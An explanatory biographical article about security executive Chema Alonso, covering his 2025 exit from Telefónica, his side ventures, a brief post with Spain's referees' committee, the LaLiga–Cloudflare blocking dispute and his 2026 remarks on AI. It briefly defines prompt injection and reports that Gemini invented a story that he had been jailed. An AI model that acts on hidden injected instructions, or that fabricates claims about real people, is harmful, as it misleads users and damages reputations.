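Telefónica's board held an emergency meeting on Saturday 18 January 2025 and replaced Álvarez-Pallete with Marc Murtra, the chairman of Indra, a Spanish defence and technology company. Telefónica gave its new shareholding structure as the reason, and said some important shareholders wanted a new stage. The Spanish state's investment company, SEPI, had become the largest shareholder, with 10%, and the Saudi company STC held 9.9%. Fortune (2025) called the change a surprise and cited Spanish press reports that Murtra was close to Pedro Sánchez's government.

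On Thursday 6 March the board changed the management below him. Telefónica announced that Sebas Muriel, who had worked for the company before and was running the advertising group GroupM in Spain, would replace Alonso as Chief Digital Officer. Alonso would advise Muriel during the transition. The board thanked Alonso for his "great drive" in the company's digital transformation over 13 years, for its data platforms and for Open Gateway. The 13 years support Lacort's date of 2012 for Alonso's arrival.

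Just before the Mobile World Congress opened, the website ADSLZone reported that he was leaving, so the story was already public when he made his last Open Gateway announcements that week. He confirmed it in a video on LinkedIn.

### Why he lost the job

Lacort wrote the same day that Alonso had produced more striking announcements than commercially successful products. He didn't think the decade had been wasted, and he praised Alonso's ability to explain technology to a traditional business. He also noted that, after the chairman, Alonso had become the best-known face of the company's transformation. That visibility probably hurt Alonso, because people remembered the launches and could ask what had become of them.

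El Cierre Digital's *What's behind the signing of former Telefónica executive Chema Alonso* is much harsher. It says that Murtra dismissed him after concluding that the millions invested had brought no results, and that the new management dismantled Kernel within months because it hadn't met expectations. It also says that several colleagues lost their jobs, including Montalvo and the technology chief Javier Martínez. It cites the newspaper El Confidencial for the dismissals, but names no source for Murtra's reasoning or the judgement on Kernel, and gives no figure for the money spent or earned. Telefónica's announcement doesn't criticise Alonso, but companies rarely criticise departing executives in press releases, so the board's thanks aren't much evidence of success.

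Ángel Vilá, the chief operating officer, and José Cerdán, the head of Telefónica Tech, lost their posts on the same day as Alonso. Ara's *Murtra revolutionizes the leadership of Telefónica* (2025) describes Vilá as Álvarez-Pallete's right-hand man. The new heads of Telefónica Tech and of the Spanish business both came from Indra. Telefónica thanked Cerdán for making his division a key source of revenue growth but still replaced him, so better figures might not have kept Alonso in his job. TelcoTitans' *New Telefónica boss wields axe* (2025) also treats Alonso's exit as part of Murtra's overhaul of the leadership.

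But Murtra kept some of the old management. He promoted Emilio Gayo, who had been at Telefónica since 2004, to replace Vilá. So he was choosing whom to keep, and an executive with a clear commercial success would have had a better chance of staying. What happened to Kernel afterwards doesn't settle the matter, since a new team might close a platform because it had failed or because it belonged to the old team. Telefónica didn't give up the work as a whole. Its profile *Sebas Muriel Herrero* dates Muriel's appointment to April 2025 and lists his responsibilities as technology, innovation, data, platforms and new digital products, which is close to Alonso's old job.

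The change of leadership explains why Alonso left when he did, and was probably enough on its own for him to lose his post. Disappointing results may have made the decision easier, but the only evidence of them is Lacort's general assessment and El Cierre Digital's unsourced account.

Alonso kept a small connection with Telefónica after he left. The company told El Cierre Digital that he was no longer an employee and sat on two advisory boards, but on no board of directors. He may have held at least one of these seats before he left, because Telefónica had included him among new members of its advisory boards while he was still Chief Digital Officer. Some media had reported that he received about €30,000 a month. Other sources told El Cierre Digital that he was paid only for the meetings he attended, which had no fixed schedule, and that the total was far less than that.

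## What has he done outside Telefónica, and since leaving it?

While he worked at Telefónica, Alonso had a small publishing house and a role in a messaging service that charges people to write to public figures. After losing his executive post in March 2025, he took three new positions between July and early August. One of them lasted 17 days because it clashed with another.

### Books and a paid inbox

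0xWord publishes technical books on computer security in Spanish. It seems to have begun as Informática 64's book series and taken its present name around 2013, when the consultancy's engineers moved to Telefónica. *Chema Alonso*, a profile in the staff directory The Org, credits Alonso with "ownership" of 0xWord, which could mean all of the company or a share. If that history is right, at least one part of Informática 64 never went to Telefónica, which is hard to reconcile with the biographies that say Telefónica simply bought the company and renamed it.

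The catalogue follows Alonso's interests fairly closely. He advertises 0xWord books on SQL injection, web technologies and quantum security beside his blog post *Despídete de RSA y muévete a la Criptografía Post-AI cuanto antes* (2026). Two newer titles deal with AI. One covers its use in penetration testing, where a company pays specialists to attack its systems and report the weaknesses. The other covers attacks on AI models, including prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a text that the model reads. Prompt injection closely resembles the attack that started Alonso's career, since in both a computer treats someone's text as a command.

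0xWord's distributors include DragonJAR in Colombia and the 8.8 security conference in Chile, so it sells through the hacker community as well as ordinary shops. The blog promotes the books, as it did Informática 64's courses in 2010.

MyPublicInbox is a website for contacting well-known people. The sender registers, buys a pack of "Tempos", the site's own currency, and spends them on a message to someone with a public profile. The company promises that the recipient will reply, according to the start-up directory Motherbase. Plain Concepts' *MyPublicInbox*, a page by the software firm that built the site, gives two reasons for the service. Public figures get more messages than they can manage, and publishing their contact details exposes them to spam, malicious software and identity theft. On MyPublicInbox they can receive messages from strangers without publishing an address.

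Charging for messages deters bulk mail. If a message cost €2, a student with one serious question might well pay, but a spammer would need €200,000 to reach 100,000 people. Computer scientists have proposed making email cost the sender something since the early 1990s, for the same reason. But a price also discourages people with little money, and a guaranteed reply can still be useless.

The Org lists Alonso as a *consejero* of MyPublicInbox. In Spanish business the word can mean a board member or an adviser, and it isn't clear from the profile which he is. He actively promotes the site on his blog, where he invites readers to use it to write to him, book a video call with him or join a public chat.

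Motherbase estimates that the company has nine employees, but doesn't name its founders or investors. It lists Telefónica among 15 large companies that have had some contact with MyPublicInbox, but the same list includes Apple, Amazon and Johnson & Johnson, all under the heading "other". This is very weak evidence that Telefónica invested in the company or bought anything from it.

### Television and talks

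Alonso was also well known to Spanish television viewers. He gave demonstrations on *El Hormiguero*, a popular evening entertainment show, and in a 2014 appearance he argued that people should distinguish hackers from cybercriminals. In 2018 he presented *Risk Alert*, a 12-part web series from the broadcaster Atresmedia.

Thinking Heads, an agency that books speakers, says Alonso also works regularly for the radio network COPE and the television channel laSexta, and directs a master's course in information security at the Universidad Europea de Madrid. In one of the talks it offers, he gives live demonstrations of social engineering, in which criminals trick people instead of breaking into machines. The agency's biography still describes him as Chief Data Officer. It also says he started at Informática 64 as a consultant in 1999 and later directed the company, while 4YFN and Nerdearla credit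 him with founding it.

### Seventeen days with the referees

On 21 July 2025 Fran Soto, the new president of the Technical Committee of Referees (CTA), presented his team, which included Alonso as adviser on technology and AI. The CTA is part of the Spanish football federation (RFEF) and chooses the referees for each match. Alonso was to help it understand and use AI in scoring referees' performances, according to Football España's *Controversial technology chief resigns from Referee Committee after 17 days*. The next day the Catalan newspaper Ara predicted, in *A Real Madrid hacker joins the new refereeing leadership* (2025), that he would have a free hand to innovate.

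Alonso had never hidden his support for Real Madrid. El Cierre Digital reported that on social media he called himself a "raulista" and an "ikerista", after the club's former captains Raúl and Iker Casillas, and posted pictures of himself in its trophy room. Football España reported that he had also made derogatory remarks about Barcelona. Those remarks were harder to defend than his support for Madrid. Nearly everybody who works in football supports a club, but an official who has insulted one will struggle to convince its fans that he is neutral.

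Alonso's appointment came at a bad time. Referees were angry about videos in which Real Madrid criticised them, and Spanish courts were investigating payments that Barcelona had made to a former vice-president of the CTA. Barcelona denies that it was buying favours. Another member of Soto's team also had a link to Real Madrid: Yolanda Parga, who kept her job as head of women's refereeing, is married to the club's match delegate. Ara thought her appointment was the most controversial, while the American sports site Yardbarker thought Alonso's was.

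Alonso replied in a public letter that he would only advise and would take no part in designing the AI tools. He also wrote that he would have nothing to do with VAR, the system in which officials review decisions on video. He added that he had some affection for Atlético Madrid too.

The letter answered the simplest fear, that a Real Madrid fan would influence decisions during matches, but it didn't entirely settle a subtler one. A system that scores referees needs a definition of a serious mistake, and referees with better scores could expect better matches. Anyone who helps shape that definition therefore has some influence over who referees Barcelona. But an adviser who really had no part in the design would have very little, and the federation accepted Alonso's explanation.

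He left on 7 August, before the season began. Football España, citing COPE, says he resigned because the post was incompatible with his new job at Cloudflare, not because of the criticism. Ara's *This is how La Liga referees will protect themselves* (2025) reports that the federation (RFEF) could not authorise the Cloudflare job, and that its president, Rafael Louzán, ended Alonso's role to protect his good relationship with Javier Tebas, the president of LaLiga. Both accounts attribute the departure to the Cloudflare job, and both could be accurate if Louzán told Alonso to choose and Alonso then resigned.

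### LaLiga against Cloudflare

LaLiga runs Spain's top two men's divisions and sells their television rights. It accuses Cloudflare of helping websites that show its matches illegally. Football España adds that Cloudflare "will now provide" the league with private user information. The "now" is almost certainly a misprint for "not", since LaLiga would be unlikely to complain about receiving the information.

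The dispute arises from how Cloudflare works. A visitor to a website that uses Cloudflare connects to one of Cloudflare's addresses, and Cloudflare fetches the page from the site's own server. This hides the server's address, so attackers can't easily flood the server with traffic. A pirate site gets the same protection, so LaLiga can't easily see who is hosting the stream.

In December 2024 a commercial court in Barcelona allowed LaLiga to have Spanish internet providers block addresses that pirate streams were using. But many of Cloudflare's customers share each address, so blocking one to stop a pirate stream can also take a bakery's online shop offline. From February 2025 many Spanish websites with no connection to football went offline on match days for this reason.

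Cloudflare answered that LaLiga had obtained the order without notifying it, and without telling the court about the obvious harm that blocking shared addresses would do to other people. LaLiga replied that Cloudflare was using its honest customers to shield the pirates. In March 2025 the court refused Cloudflare's request to annul the order. The blocking continued into the 2025–26 season, by which time Alonso was working for Cloudflare.

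LaLiga and Cloudflare both have a reasonable point. A football match lasts two hours, so a complaint that Cloudflare handles the next morning comes too late to help LaLiga. But Cloudflare can tell which customer is running the stream and could act against that customer alone, while blocking the IP address affects everyone who shares it. A faster way to report pirate sites to Cloudflare would help, provided Cloudflare was willing to act within minutes on a request from LaLiga or a court.

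Telefónica has a large interest in the outcome because it sells LaLiga matches to its television customers, and free streams give people a reason not to subscribe. Its television business joined LaLiga in seeking the court order, and its internet business is one of the providers that carry out the blocks. Alonso was still on Telefónica's executive committee when the court granted the order, although there is no sign that he was involved. Eight months later he was a vice president of the company on the other side of the dispute.

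He may have kept his seats on Telefónica's advisory boards for a time while working at Cloudflare. The Org lists these seats alongside his Cloudflare job, but it also lists his old executive posts as if he still held them, so it isn't good evidence that he kept the seats after August.

### Europa Press and the job at Cloudflare

Alonso's third new position that summer was at Europa Press, a private Spanish news agency. The Org dates it to July 2025 and again uses the word *consejero*, which can mean either "director" or "adviser". This probably explains why TelcoTitans' *Hacker turned referee* calls him a director of the agency and El Cierre Digital calls him an adviser. A director, unlike an adviser, votes on a company's decisions and is legally responsible for them.

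Miguel Arrufat, owner of the UNIR education group, had recently bought Europa Press. According to El Cierre Digital's unnamed sources, he wanted Alonso's experience with AI and big data for a plan to automate parts of the agency's journalism, from analysing data to writing and distributing stories. Alonso had spoken regularly at UNIR events and was close to Arrufat. El Cierre Digital published its article at the start of this work, so it covers the plan but no results.

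At Cloudflare his work was mainly commercial. TelcoTitans' *Telefónica's ex-digital chief Alonso joins cybersecurity player Cloudflare* describes his task as driving international expansion, and 4YFN adds that he was to strengthen the company in Europe and Latin America and build alliances. This suited him well, because Telefónica had operated in many of the same countries and he had spent his last years there signing agreements with other technology companies over Open Gateway. When he became Cloudflare's head of international development, the company was in a dispute with the national football league in Spain, his home country.

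Alonso joined Cloudflare five months after he lost his post at Telefónica. The summary of his interview with Tomé, which Cloudflare broadcast in March 2026, therefore oversimplifies when it says that he left Telefónica "to join Cloudflare". He stayed at Cloudflare for about 15 months before moving to Meta.

### What he said about AI in 2026

In the March interview Alonso discussed AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps by themselves, in "capture the flag" contests. Teams in these contests score by breaking into computer systems that the organisers have deliberately made vulnerable and finding short pieces of text hidden there. The interview circulated under SecuritySenses' title *AI Agents Now Rank With the Top 3 Hacking Teams*, which gives its main claim. Neither the title nor the programme's summary identifies the contest.

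A contest is easier than a real attack in one respect, because the organisers guarantee a weakness to find. A real company may not have one that the agent can use. But an agent that fails against one company can easily move on to the next, so a criminal doesn't need it to succeed often. The automated attack chains that are Alonso's other subject make this more serious because they run around the clock. An attack chain is the sequence from finding a target to breaking in and stealing data. When people had to do each step, their working hours limited how many targets they could attack.

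He also talked about the black market for "zero-day" vulnerabilities, which are flaws that a product's maker doesn't yet know about. He described how Google's AI model Gemini once generated a false story that he had been to jail.

Venegas (2026) interviewed Alonso for the technology magazine Computer Hoy, which published the article on 22 November, the day before Alonso was due to start at Meta. Alonso said that AI can exploit vulnerabilities "with a single prompt", meaning that an attacker now only needs to type a request. He also argued that removing Cloudflare from a country could harm its economy. This is a fair description of the risk, since so many businesses depend on one company, but it is also the argument Cloudflare needed to make against LaLiga's blocks.

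According to the headline, he said that Cloudflare blocks "232 billones" of attacks a day. A Spanish *billón* is an English trillion, so this would be 232 trillion attacks a day, or nearly 2.7 billion a second. That can't be right, because it is more than 30 times the roughly 80 million web requests a second that Cloudflare's entire network handled in 2025.

The number was almost certainly 232 billion in the English sense, which in Spanish is "232.000 millones". Cloudflare has said in its publicity in recent years that it blocks around 200 billion threats a day. Either Alonso or the magazine probably carried the English word over into Spanish, which made the figure a thousand times too large.

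Even the corrected figure of 232 billion makes sense only if it counts individual requests or something similar, rather than separate attempts by criminals. Cloudflare (2026) counted more than 8,200 DDoS attacks an hour in the third quarter of the year, or about 197,000 a day. In a DDoS attack, many computers flood a website with traffic until it stops working. This is only one type of attack, but a single one can involve millions of requests.

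In December Alonso published a blog post whose title means "Say goodbye to RSA and move to post-AI cryptography as soon as possible". RSA is a widely used encryption method that relies on the difficulty of splitting a very large number into its prime factors. "Post-AI" plays on "post-quantum", the usual name for methods that should withstand quantum computers, and implies that AI has become another reason to hurry.

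### Honours

| Honour | Given by | Date | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most Valuable Professional | Microsoft | Yearly, from 2004 or 2005 to 2016 or later | Expertise in corporate security |
| Honorary ambassador | His computing school at the Universidad Politécnica de Madrid | 2012 | Probably his success as a former student |
| Cross of Merit, white class | Civil Guard | May 2017 | Help with cybersecurity initiatives |
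| Honorary doctorate | Universidad Rey Juan Carlos | January 2020 | His career in computer security |
| 16th of 50 most influential chief marketing officers | Forbes | June 2022 | Influence in marketing |

Sources disagree on how long he held the Microsoft award. INCIBE says 12 years, and Thinking Heads gives the dates 2005 to 2016, which is also 12 years if both are counted. The summary of the Cloudflare interview gives 14. The database textbook he co-wrote dates his first award to 2004, which would make 13 if Thinking Heads is right about the last one. Twelve has the best support, because INCIBE wrote its biography when he was already Chief Digital Consumer Officer, several years after 2016, so the run had ended.

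The Civil Guard, one of Spain's two national police forces, gave Alonso a medal, the newspaper 20minutos reported on 19 May 2017. The timing was awkward because the WannaCry attack had forced Telefónica to switch off its computers a week earlier. The force had probably chosen him before the attack, since it usually gives out medals around 13 May, the anniversary of its founding.

Alonso was a security researcher and never Telefónica's chief marketing officer, but in 2022 he was responsible for online sales and products for the home, which overlap with marketing. Forbes's ranking also drew heavily on attention in the press and on social media, and few technology executives in Spain attracted as much.
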